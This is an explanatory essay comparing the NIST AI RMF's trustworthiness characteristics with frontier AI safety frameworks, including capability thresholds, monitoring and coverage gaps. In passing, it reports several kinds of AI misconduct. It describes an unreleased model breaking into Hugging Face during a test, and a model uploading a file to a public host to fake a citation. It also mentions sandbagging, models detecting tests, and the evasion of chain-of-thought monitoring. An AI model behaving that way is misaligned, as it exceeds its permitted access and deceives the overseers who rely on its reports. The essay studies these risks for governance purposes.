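# Catastrophic risk in frontier AI frameworks and the seven trustworthiness characteristics of the NIST AI RMF

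## The NIST framework and the frontier safety frameworks

In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency responsible for measurement and technical standards, published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI systems. Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI, two companies that build the most capable AI models, each published a frontier safety framework, also called a frontier framework. In this kind of policy, a developer sets out how it will test its most powerful models for the most serious dangers and what protections it will put in place if it finds them.

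The NIST AI RMF lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including fairness, privacy and explainability. Developers' frontier safety frameworks deal mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over models. Some readers see this difference as a sensible division of labor, while others see a gap. Both groups quote NIST in support, so the wording of the AI RMF matters.

### What the AI RMF is and who uses it

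Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST wrote it using input from three workshops and public comments on two drafts. The framework is for "AI actors", the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's term for anyone who plays an active part in the life cycle of an AI system. These include the developer, who trains a model, and the deployer, who uses it for a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants. NIST also writes for a second audience of advocacy groups, researchers and people whom a system may affect, and expects them to inform the AI actors.

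The AI RMF is voluntary. It divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each broken into categories, and organizations can choose which categories to use. One item under "govern" is to build the characteristics of trustworthy AI into the organization's policies and practices, but a company can skip that item and still truthfully say it draws on the AI RMF. NIST is now revising the framework, and its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, points to examples of organizations that build on it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the AI RMF among the standards that inform the company's approach.

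NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which may affect a person, a group, an organization, society or the planet. It lets each organization set its own "risk tolerance", meaning its readiness to bear risk to achieve a goal, within legal and sector requirements, rather than prescribing one.

### The seven characteristics

The first characteristic is "valid and reliable", and NIST takes the definitions of both terms from international standards. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. For example, a program that types up doctors' dictated notes is valid if tests with real doctors, including some with regional accents, show that the transcripts are good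 enough for patient records. It is reliable if it works as well on a crowded ward six months later.

A system is "safe" if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. A delivery robot that halts when a child steps into its path is safe in this sense. To make systems safe, NIST recommends rigorous simulation, testing in the domain of use, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut a system down. This is the part of NIST's advice closest to how frontier developers work.

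NIST's "secure and resilient" characteristic covers two related properties. A resilient system withstands unexpected events, or degrades gracefully when it cannot. A secure system keeps intruders out, so its data and functions stay confidential, intact and available. A bank's chatbot is secure if no customer can trick it into revealing another customer's balance, and resilient if it passes customers to human staff when its servers go down. NIST lists model theft and training data poisoning among the common concerns.

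NIST defines only the second half of "accountable and transparent." Transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. NIST says that accountability, which ordinarily means being answerable for outcomes, "presupposes" transparency, but it never specifies to whom anyone must answer. It does link transparency to redress for people harmed by wrong outputs. Suppose a landlord's screening program rejects a tenant. The system is transparent if she can learn that a program scored her and which records it used, and there is accountability to her if the landlord or the vendor has to answer for a mistake. A developer that answers to its own board for the same program has a different kind of accountability, and NIST's wording allows both.

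Under "explainable and interpretable", NIST distinguishes three terms. Transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user. When a bank's model rejects a loan application, an explanation shows the bank's staff how the model weighed income, debts and payment history. An interpretation helps the applicant understand that her monthly debts are too high for a loan of that size. AI researchers often use "interpretability" for the study of a model's internal workings, which is closer to what NIST calls explainability, so anyone comparing the documents has to keep the two senses apart.

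In the characteristic "privacy-enhanced", privacy refers to the norms and practices that help to safeguard human autonomy, identity and dignity. It includes freedom from intrusion and a person's control over what others learn about her. NIST adds a danger specific to AI, that a system may infer private facts nobody disclosed. A fitness app intrudes on a user's privacy if it works out from her sleep and pulse data that she is pregnant, even if the company's servers are perfectly secure.

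The last characteristic is "fair, with harmful bias managed". Fairness includes concerns for equality and equity, which an organization addresses by dealing with harmful bias and discrimination. NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias, all of which can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. Systemic bias lies in institutions and society, computational and statistical bias often stems from unrepresentative samples, and human-cognitive bias lies in how people read and use a system's output. Removing bias does not guarantee fairness. For example, a hiring program may score men and women evenly and still be unfair to a blind applicant whose screen reader cannot open the test.

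### How the characteristics relate to one another

NIST arranges the seven characteristics in a diagram. "Valid and reliable" forms the base because NIST regards it as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. "Accountable and transparent" is a tall box at the side because it relates to all the others. The remaining five are in a single row, so fairness, privacy and explainability are level with safety and security.

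The characteristics drawn in a row do not carry equal weight in every decision. In the text around the drawing, NIST writes that tradeoffs are usually involved, that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting, and that some will matter more than others in a given situation. To make a system interpretable, for example, an organization may have to give up some privacy or predictive accuracy. Where data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which can then affect decisions about fairness. Analysis can reveal these tradeoffs but cannot settle them, because the choice depends on the values at stake. NIST wants organizations to settle them transparently and in a way they can justify.

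In the same passage, however, NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". It calls highly secure but unfair systems undesirable, along with accurate but opaque ones. The two ideas are compatible if the setting first determines which characteristics apply, and the weakest of those then limits trustworthiness. On this reading, a developer may leave aside a characteristic that has no bearing on the setting, but strong security does not make up for weak fairness where fairness is relevant.

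NIST is more definite about priority. It says that safety risks with a potential for serious injury or death call for the most urgent attention and the most thorough process. This partly supports the frontier frameworks' focus on catastrophic risk, but the potential death of one person is enough to meet NIST's criterion, and the frontier developers set their thresholds far higher. Giving some risks priority also does not remove the need to manage the others. For instance, NIST suggests a higher initial priority for systems trained on large sets of sensitive or personal data, and for systems whose outputs affect people directly or indirectly.

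Section 1.2.3 of the AI RMF, on prioritization, contains a stopping rule. If a system presents unacceptable risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage the risk sufficiently. NIST gives three examples of unacceptable risk: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are actually occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. Catastrophic risk is therefore only one ground for stopping, and a system that is already doing severe harm to a modest number of people could meet the second example. But NIST does not define "catastrophic", offers no test for deciding when such a risk is present, and leaves the organization to judge what is unacceptable. The rule sets a condition for release without a way to measure whether a system meets it, and the frontier frameworks try to supply that measurement.

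### Frontier frameworks and capability thresholds

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, came up with the idea of such a policy and called it a "responsible scaling policy". Anthropic adopted the name and issued the first version of its policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework.

The frontier safety frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require stated safeguards once a model reaches them. The developer first picks an area of danger and works out how a model could contribute to a disaster there. It then describes in advance the ability that would make the danger real, tests its models for signs of that ability, and sets protections for each level. In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI uses five criteria to choose three such areas: biological and chemical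 weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical".

In the biological and chemical area, for example, a model is High if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures the help against what the novice could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A High model needs security controls, and it needs safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. At that level, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard. An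 internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI applied the mechanism to a real case in the summer of 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. Development continued under the new controls. On September 1, OpenAI concluded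 in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first model it had placed at that level.

A threshold can therefore change what a company does, but the company itself writes, interprets and revises it. The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI was already rewriting the policy in August, as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely date from 2023. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it advances from research to use by employees and from there to the public. OpenAI had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to gain time to meet its safety standards.

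Anthropic's thresholds are less binding. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings (systems that might, for example, sabotage the work of the company that runs them), and the automation of research in key fields. For each threshold, a table shows what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known weapons, the company's plan includes classifiers that block dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, and security measures for the model. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

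Safety frameworks began with a few companies and became general practice after the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which the South Korean and British governments co-hosted. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary and largely let the signatories set their own thresholds, which helps explain why the frameworks have similar structures but differ on what counts as a catastrophe.

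### Where each developer sets the bar

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI acknowledges that this is a high bar and says it wants to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size.

OpenAI has a second document with a lower threshold, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The "thousands" in the first document means at least 2,000 deaths, which is forty times as many, and the financial threshold there is at least two hundred times as high. A chemical release that killed eighty people would exceed the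 death threshold in the second document but not the one in the first.

OpenAI says the difference comes from the documents' purposes. The newer document is meant to meet legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach, sets out the company's own view of the most serious risks. The numbers in the legal document follow the word "including", so it can also cover risks that do not reach them. One risk it lists is harmful manipulation, such as election interference or campaigns to manipulate public opinion, which may cause no deaths. OpenAI has only an exploratory approach to that risk so far, and it expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing before it.

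Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the words, to refer to the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. It sets no general figure, and it handles laws with numerical definitions, including California's, in separate compliance documents. Such a definition is harder to game than a number but also harder to check, since two honest readers can disagree about whether an event would destabilize global systems. The policy is more concrete about novel weapons, by which Anthropic means those that could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

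Because of these differences, whether a harm counts as catastrophic depends on the definition used. One OpenAI document can cover a risk that the other does not, so the claim that "frontier frameworks cover catastrophic risk" has no fixed meaning unless the speaker specifies whose definition they mean.

### Properties of a system, dangers of a model

The frameworks differ in kind as well as scope. NIST lists properties of a system in its context of use, while the frontier developers list dangers that arise from what a model can do and try to detect them before the model has any particular use. The fairness of a hiring tool, for example, depends on the employer's records, the cut-off score and the applicants as well as the model. But the developer can test whether the same model can help a novice make a pathogen before it has any customers. NIST observes that organizations developing an AI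 system often lack information about how others may use it, but holds that developers and deployers share responsibility for making it trustworthy. A developer that doesn't know the final use therefore still bears some of that responsibility.

Searching the frontier frameworks for NIST's terms is a poor way to find out what they contain. OpenAI's controls against model theft belong under NIST's "secure" whether or not anyone uses that label. The Frontier Governance Framework does use the word "privacy", but in the name of a program that protects model weights, training data and customer data from unauthorized access. NIST's idea of privacy is broader and includes consent and what a system infers about people.

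A company does not have to put all its safeguards in one document, either. Anthropic states that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts deal with concerns other than catastrophe. OpenAI says its wider safety measures address many harms below its threshold for severe harm. A word's absence from a framework therefore does not by itself show that a safeguard is missing. However, these are the companies' own descriptions of their work, and they do not show how much protection the other measures provide.

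## What frontier frameworks say about each of the seven characteristics

A frontier framework's coverage of a characteristic depends on what the developer commits to do, whatever terms it uses. Coverage mostly falls into three grades. A characteristic has a release condition if the developer says it will not deploy a model without a certain test result or safeguard. It gets a mention if the developer discusses it but does not make any release depend on it. It is absent if no risk category, threshold or required safeguard addresses it.

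Anthropic's policy gets an intermediate grade, "commitment". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of the policy by the research institute GovAI, reports that in the first version Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of danger. Anthropic no longer makes that promise unconditionally, but it still commits to putting specific protections in place. It develops some of them further in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments".

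### The versions in force

Both companies have been changing their rules quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, ending with version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. In November, UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch story about a filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, reported that Anthropic was considering a policy update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

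OpenAI's position is less settled. On August 18, the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework and needed a broader approach beyond it, but gave no date. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in July OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework.

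OpenAI was still applying its existing framework when it classified Astra two weeks after the announcement. On September 28, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about a system's risks. OpenAI said in the document that it was still working on a framework to codify those practices. It has therefore issued new rules piece by piece, and version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, remains the text to grade.

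The August announcement also gives some idea of what a third version would contain. OpenAI wants to combine monitoring to detect worrying behavior, alignment to make harmful or unauthorized actions less likely, and security measures to limit what a model can reach. All three safeguards extend the parts of trustworthiness that the company already covers most thoroughly. OpenAI did not announce any new work on fairness or on explanations for the people a model affects.

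### The grades for Anthropic and OpenAI

The table shows grades for the two developers that published the first frameworks. OpenAI's grades are based on both its Preparedness Framework and its Frontier Governance Framework.

| Characteristic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Mention, for tests of danger: models may learn to "detect and manipulate testing" | Mention, for tests of danger: "Adopt elicitation approach that overcomes sandbagging" |
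| Safe | Commitment, for catastrophic harm: "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | Release condition, for severe harm: no deployment "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized" |
| Secure and resilient | Commitment: "a number of noteworthy security controls" | Release condition: "Require security controls meeting High standard" |
| Accountable and transparent | Commitment to reports and outside review; no redress for a harmed person | Release condition for internal approval: leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations"; no redress for a harmed person |
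| Explainable and interpretable | Commitment, for the developer's own use: "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" | Mention, for the developer's own use. Frontier Governance Framework: "the capability to evade chain of thought monitoring" |
| Privacy-enhanced | Absent | Mention, chiefly as data security. Frontier Governance Framework: "Information Security and Privacy Program" |
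| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Absent | Absent |

### Valid and reliable

NIST asks whether a system is valid for its intended use, while frontier developers are mostly concerned with whether their tests for danger measure what they are supposed to.

OpenAI begins with quick evaluations that measure proxies for a dangerous ability. For example, a company can test how well a model solves laboratory problems, since it cannot ask a novice to build a pathogen. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score does not establish that the model has one, so OpenAI also draws on testing by human experts and, in some cases, longer evaluations by outside organizations. It treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later get more out of the same model with better tools or prompts.

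Models can also distort test results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "sandbagging" as responding to a safety test in a way that differs significantly from how the model performs under real conditions. If a model sandbags, testers must find a method that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. Anthropic's August risk assessment lists a related limitation, which is that its models may recognize when they are being tested more often than the company believes.

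NIST treats reliability as a virtue, but in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, consistent performance can be a warning sign. A model moves up the cyber scale if it "demonstrates consistency in operations" that spread damage or avoid discovery, and up the loss-of-control scale if it can reliably evade detection. A model too weak and erratic to help an attacker would not move up either scale, even if it made serious errors in ordinary use, such as transcribing a patient's allergies incorrectly.

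One developer, Elon Musk's xAI, comes closer to NIST's meaning. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) allowed deployment only if, among other conditions, a model answered dishonestly in less than half of cases on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. This condition concerns ordinary trustworthiness, although it permitted frequent dishonesty and xAI included it to guard against loss of control.

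### Safe

The frameworks set their clearest release conditions for safety, but the harms they cover are far graver than NIST's definition requires. OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement show how specific these conditions can be. A model is rated High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It is rated Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be achieving a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

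OpenAI also has "Research Categories", which are dangers it studies but does not yet track with thresholds. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, models that resist shutdown and copy themselves, and models that undermine their own safeguards. The consequences for these categories are looser. For nuclear threats, OpenAI says it would heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government. OpenAI must have a way to measure a danger before setting a release condition for it, even if the danger could plausibly kill thousands.

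The Frontier Governance Framework also covers some harms that fall below the casualty figures. Under loss of control, OpenAI includes anything a model does on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, so a single extortion would count. However, OpenAI calls most of its levels for loss of control exploratory, so it is not clear how one such case would affect a release.

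Anthropic bases its approach to safety on arguments as well as model abilities. Its threshold for misaligned systems applies when companies or governments rely heavily on an AI system, give it access to sensitive assets, and could plausibly suffer sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic then recommends that any frontier developer make a strong case that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic itself promises to publish what it knows about its models' abilities and tendencies, and the overall level of risk. It expects to meet the wider recommendation continually but says it cannot guarantee this.

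Other large developers chose similar dangers in the frameworks they published in 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and addressed models that might undermine human control. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* covered weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, while Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* covered weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* had the narrowest list, covering only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. These developers' lists differed on manipulation and autonomy, but none of the five lists, counting xAI's, included a separate threshold for discrimination.

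### Secure and resilient

The frameworks come closest to NIST on security. OpenAI requires High-standard security controls for every kind of model at its High level. These controls are the only safeguard it lists for self-improvement at that level, because someone who stole such a model could use it without any of the company's restrictions.

The measures are standard security practice. OpenAI encrypts unreleased models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and requires several people to approve access to them. It screens and trains staff, runs models in closed environments with restricted outgoing connections, and pays for outside audits. Anthropic goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help create novel weapons, it suggests protection roughly equal to the fourth of five security levels devised by RAND, a research organization.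 For models that can automate research in key fields, it wants controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass.

These measures mainly protect the model from theft and prevent it from harming the outside world. They do less for resilience, which NIST also asks for. OpenAI mentions the availability of its "critical assets", but neither company makes release depend on whether a hospital or bank can keep operating when the model goes down.

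During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. A security requirement in a framework therefore did not ensure that the right safeguard was running.

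Afterwards, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its earlier Sol model. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step of its output and send suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI also redesigned its research systems so that breaking into one does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. This is close to what NIST means by resilience, although OpenAI is protecting its own laboratory rather than a customer's service.

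### Accountable and transparent

The frameworks provide for a good deal of accountability, nearly all of it to the company's own leaders, regulators or expert reviewers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out an internal approval process. The Frontier Governance Framework adds a second board to that process for European purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which is responsible for compliance with the EU's code of practice. OpenAI must publish the reasons for any material change to the Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days, and it reviews the whole document at least once a year.

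Regulators get incident reports and model reports. After an incident, OpenAI investigates the cause and checks whether the law requires it to tell the authorities. Twice a year, it decides whether the report on each of its most capable models needs an update. The public gets a system card, a report released with a new model that describes its test results and safeguards.

Outside review is growing, though the wording varies in strength. In the governance framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from external experts. Anthropic aims to have credible outsiders review its Risk Reports. For the reports it plans to issue at its threshold for automated research, it commits to at least one reviewer who is expert, candid and disinterested. Anthropic's August 2026 report also has a section in which Claude, the company's own AI model, reviews the assessment of danger from misaligned models.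 This may help find mistakes, but it is hardly independent scrutiny.

OpenAI went further in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company invited four research organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to examine its models from inside the company, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. They look at alignment, safeguards and monitoring. That list does not include bias or the handling of personal data, so the assessments are more independent but no broader in scope.

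In September, OpenAI also published a scheme for disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways, possibly before it has finished investigating them, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. It described six earlier incidents at the same time. In one, from October 2025, a model in a test could not find the information it was supposed to cite, so it uploaded a file to a public hosting service and tried to cite that. The harm was slight, and such a case would not have reached a catastrophic threshold. But OpenAI's own senior safety staff decide which reports to pursue, and the company has yet to develop more objective criteria with outsiders.

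None of this gives a person harmed by a model any standing of her own. The closest provision is in the governance framework, where OpenAI lists support tickets and external reporting forms among the ways it may learn of an incident. A tenant wrongly rejected by a screening program could complain, and if OpenAI treated her complaint as a safety incident, it would look for the root cause and perhaps fix it. But OpenAI does not promise her a reply, a correction of the decision or compensation, whereas NIST links transparency to redress for people in her position.

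### Explainable and interpretable

Both companies want to understand, for their own use, how their models reach their outputs. Anthropic commits to systematically assessing its models' behavior, making meaningful use of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings. This commitment falls under its threshold for automated research, where the company fears that a model may have acquired dangerous goals during training.

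OpenAI relies on a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. The Frontier Governance Framework places a model in a higher risk tier if it can evade monitoring of this reasoning. The detectors OpenAI introduced in August 2026 also examine the network's internals. Such tools give explainability a place in the frameworks, though this doesn't show that they are necessary to prevent a catastrophe.

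The frameworks give explainability and interpretability a narrower role than NIST had in mind. A detector may help an OpenAI engineer notice that a model is planning to steal a password, but it doesn't explain why a bank's program turned down a loan applicant. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires that anyone be able to give her that explanation before it releases a model. Much of the explanation would have to come from the bank, which could give a better one if the developer had built and tested the model with such explanations in mind.

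### Privacy-enhanced

OpenAI's framework addresses privacy mainly as protection against intruders, but the standards it cites suggest a slightly broader approach. OpenAI aligns its security and privacy program with four international standards. One of them, ISO 27701, covers how an organization manages personal information, including its duties to the people concerned, so following it requires more than keeping the data secure.

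OpenAI, however, sets no test for what a model may infer about people, and its governance framework has no risk tier for disclosing those inferences. For example, a model could infer from a user's messages that she is ill and tell her employer's chatbot administrator, with no intruder involved.

Some safeguards also lead companies to collect more information about people. For its most advanced systems, Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for worrying conduct by employees as well as models. It also uses threat intelligence to find people who try to get around its protections. Such monitoring may well be justified when the danger is a biological weapon, but it involves the sort of tradeoff between security and privacy that NIST wants organizations to settle openly. If a framework has no privacy condition,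 outsiders have little basis for judging how the company settled that tradeoff.

### Fair, with harmful bias managed

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a threshold, risk category or required safeguard for fairness. OpenAI's reason lies in the five criteria it uses to decide which risks to track. A risk must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be "net new", meaning nobody could cause the same outcome with the tools of 2021, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

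Suppose thousands of employers use the same model to rank job applicants, and the model marks down people with gaps in their employment, many of them mothers. This example fails at least one of OpenAI's criteria and probably more. The causal path is plausible, and researchers can measure the effect by submitting matched applications. But the harm may not meet OpenAI's high bar for severity, and biased hiring is much older than frontier AI. OpenAI does allow a risk to count as new if AI makes it possible at a new scale or cost, so an advocate could argue that this one qualifies. However, the harm builds up over years, and an employer can in principle correct it.

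The rule for choosing risks therefore excludes discrimination, and a more thorough search under the same rule would not add it. The Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower threshold for deaths and financial losses, but its four categories (cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control) also exclude discrimination.

### The exceptions at NVIDIA and Cohere

NVIDIA and Cohere do include discrimination. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of the industry's policies, describes both companies as emphasizing risks specific to particular domains. Both have commercial reasons to think about ordinary use. NVIDIA makes most of the chips that train AI models and also releases models for others to build on, while Cohere sells language models to businesses.

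NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (2025) lists unlawful discrimination on a large scale as a frontier risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that frontier frameworks ignore fairness, but it covers only part of what NIST means by fairness. The category includes only discrimination that is both unlawful and widespread, so a hiring test that a blind applicant's screen reader cannot open might be unfair and still fall outside it.

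Cohere took a different approach in its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025), considering what could go wrong when a business uses a model in good faith as well as what a malicious user might do. Its examples of harm from good-faith use included illegal discrimination and code with security flaws. It had in mind customers such as an employer who uses a model to summarize résumés. On privacy, Cohere focused on protecting its customers' data, which is similar to OpenAI's approach.

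Cohere considered a new model acceptable for release if tests showed no significant decline from the models it had already launched. Where those tests include bias, fairness is a condition of release, but a weak one, since a new model may be as biased as the last. Cohere's framework does show that a developer can cover discrimination and misuse in the same document without treating discrimination as a catastrophe.

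### What outside assessments add

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, supports this reading across the industry. It found that frontier frameworks give less emphasis to some risks, such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery.

Both examples fall under privacy in NIST's framework. Unlike a biased hiring tool, a fake sexual image can gravely harm one identifiable person within hours, and a developer can test before release whether its model will produce one. Neither the lack of a known use nor the difficulty of measurement explains why such a harm should receive less attention. A more likely explanation is that a single incident has few victims. However, "less emphasis" does not mean no attention, and companies may forbid such images in their usage rules.

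The most detailed scoring of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) applies 65 criteria, based on practice in safety-critical industries, to the frameworks of twelve companies. The criteria fall into four groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

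The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best existing practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52 percent. One of the most common weaknesses was the lack of a numerical risk tolerance, which states how likely a given harm may be before the company considers it unacceptable. A threshold such as "gives a novice meaningful help" describes an ability but does not specify how many attacks the developer expects to result. The scores predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's policy, so they do not apply to the texts now in force.

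SaferAI's grading criteria cover largely the same risks as the frameworks being graded. The known risks they cover are mainly dangers such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control. Companies also earn credit for looking for unknown risks and for explaining why they exclude a known one. A developer could therefore earn credit for giving a good reason to exclude discrimination, and could score well without testing for fairness. The low scores are evidence that the frameworks handle their chosen risks less rigorously than other safety-critical industries would, but they provide almost no evidence about the trustworthiness characteristics the frameworks leave out.

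## The case for a framework limited to catastrophic risk

Anthropic and OpenAI deliberately left discrimination and most privacy harms out of their frameworks, and both have explained why. Anthropic writes of catastrophic risks that "they are not the only risks we consider important". It wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to focus on the central measures against the catastrophes it ranks highest, rather than cover every obligation the company has. Someone who cares a great deal about discrimination could still accept this argument, because it is about what one document can usefully do.

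OpenAI defends its high bar for severe harm as a matter of proportion. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the second version, promised a sharper focus on "the specific risks that matter most". OpenAI has separated the framework's work on severe risks from its other safety efforts since the first version. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023 listed work on bias and on hallucination (a model's confident false statements) among those other efforts.

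The Frontier Model Forum has published the fullest version of the argument. The Forum is an industry body whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), it notes that many developers already have general policies for a wide range of AI risks, but argues that these may not be adequate for a few extreme dangers, partly because nobody has yet seen the models that would create them. A frontier framework adds a second layer of scrutiny for those dangers alone. The Forum compares this with nuclear energy, finance and national security, where organizations also separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions.

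According to the Forum, four features make a risk suitable for this treatment. The model must add more to the danger than a search engine would. The harm must be severe and large in scale, which the Forum takes to mean severe harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in economic damage. There must be a credible path to that harm, even if unlikely. Finally, the harm must be of a kind that could be sudden or irreversible.

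The Forum also argues that most governments acknowledge the dangers in the frameworks and that international law already covers some of them, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI risks. A company that sells the same model in many countries will find it easier to write one rule about nerve agents than one rule about fair hiring. This is a sensible reason for caution about fairness, but it does not apply to everything the frameworks leave out, since people disagree much less about fake sexual images of real people than about fair hiring. The Forum's members wrote the frameworks it describes, so its report is good evidence of how they reason but only weak evidence that they are right.

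The "if-then" format of the frameworks is another reason to limit them to catastrophic risk. METR's original idea was that a developer would promise to have matching safeguards in place, or stop, if a model showed a stated dangerous ability. In May 2025, Anthropic still summarized its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum values such conditions because they let a developer avoid spending money too early on protection against a danger that may be years away, while also avoiding starting too late.

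Discrimination does not fit the if-then format well. Employers were using biased screening tools before frontier models existed, so a developer has no future ability to watch for. But since the harm already exists, a safeguard against it needs no "if" and would be due now.

### OpenAI's five criteria and four cases

OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for the five criteria that keep discrimination off its list. Their full definitions determine which risks become "Tracked Categories", with thresholds and required safeguards:

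- **Plausible:** it is possible to identify a causal path by which frontier AI enables a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for the severe harm.
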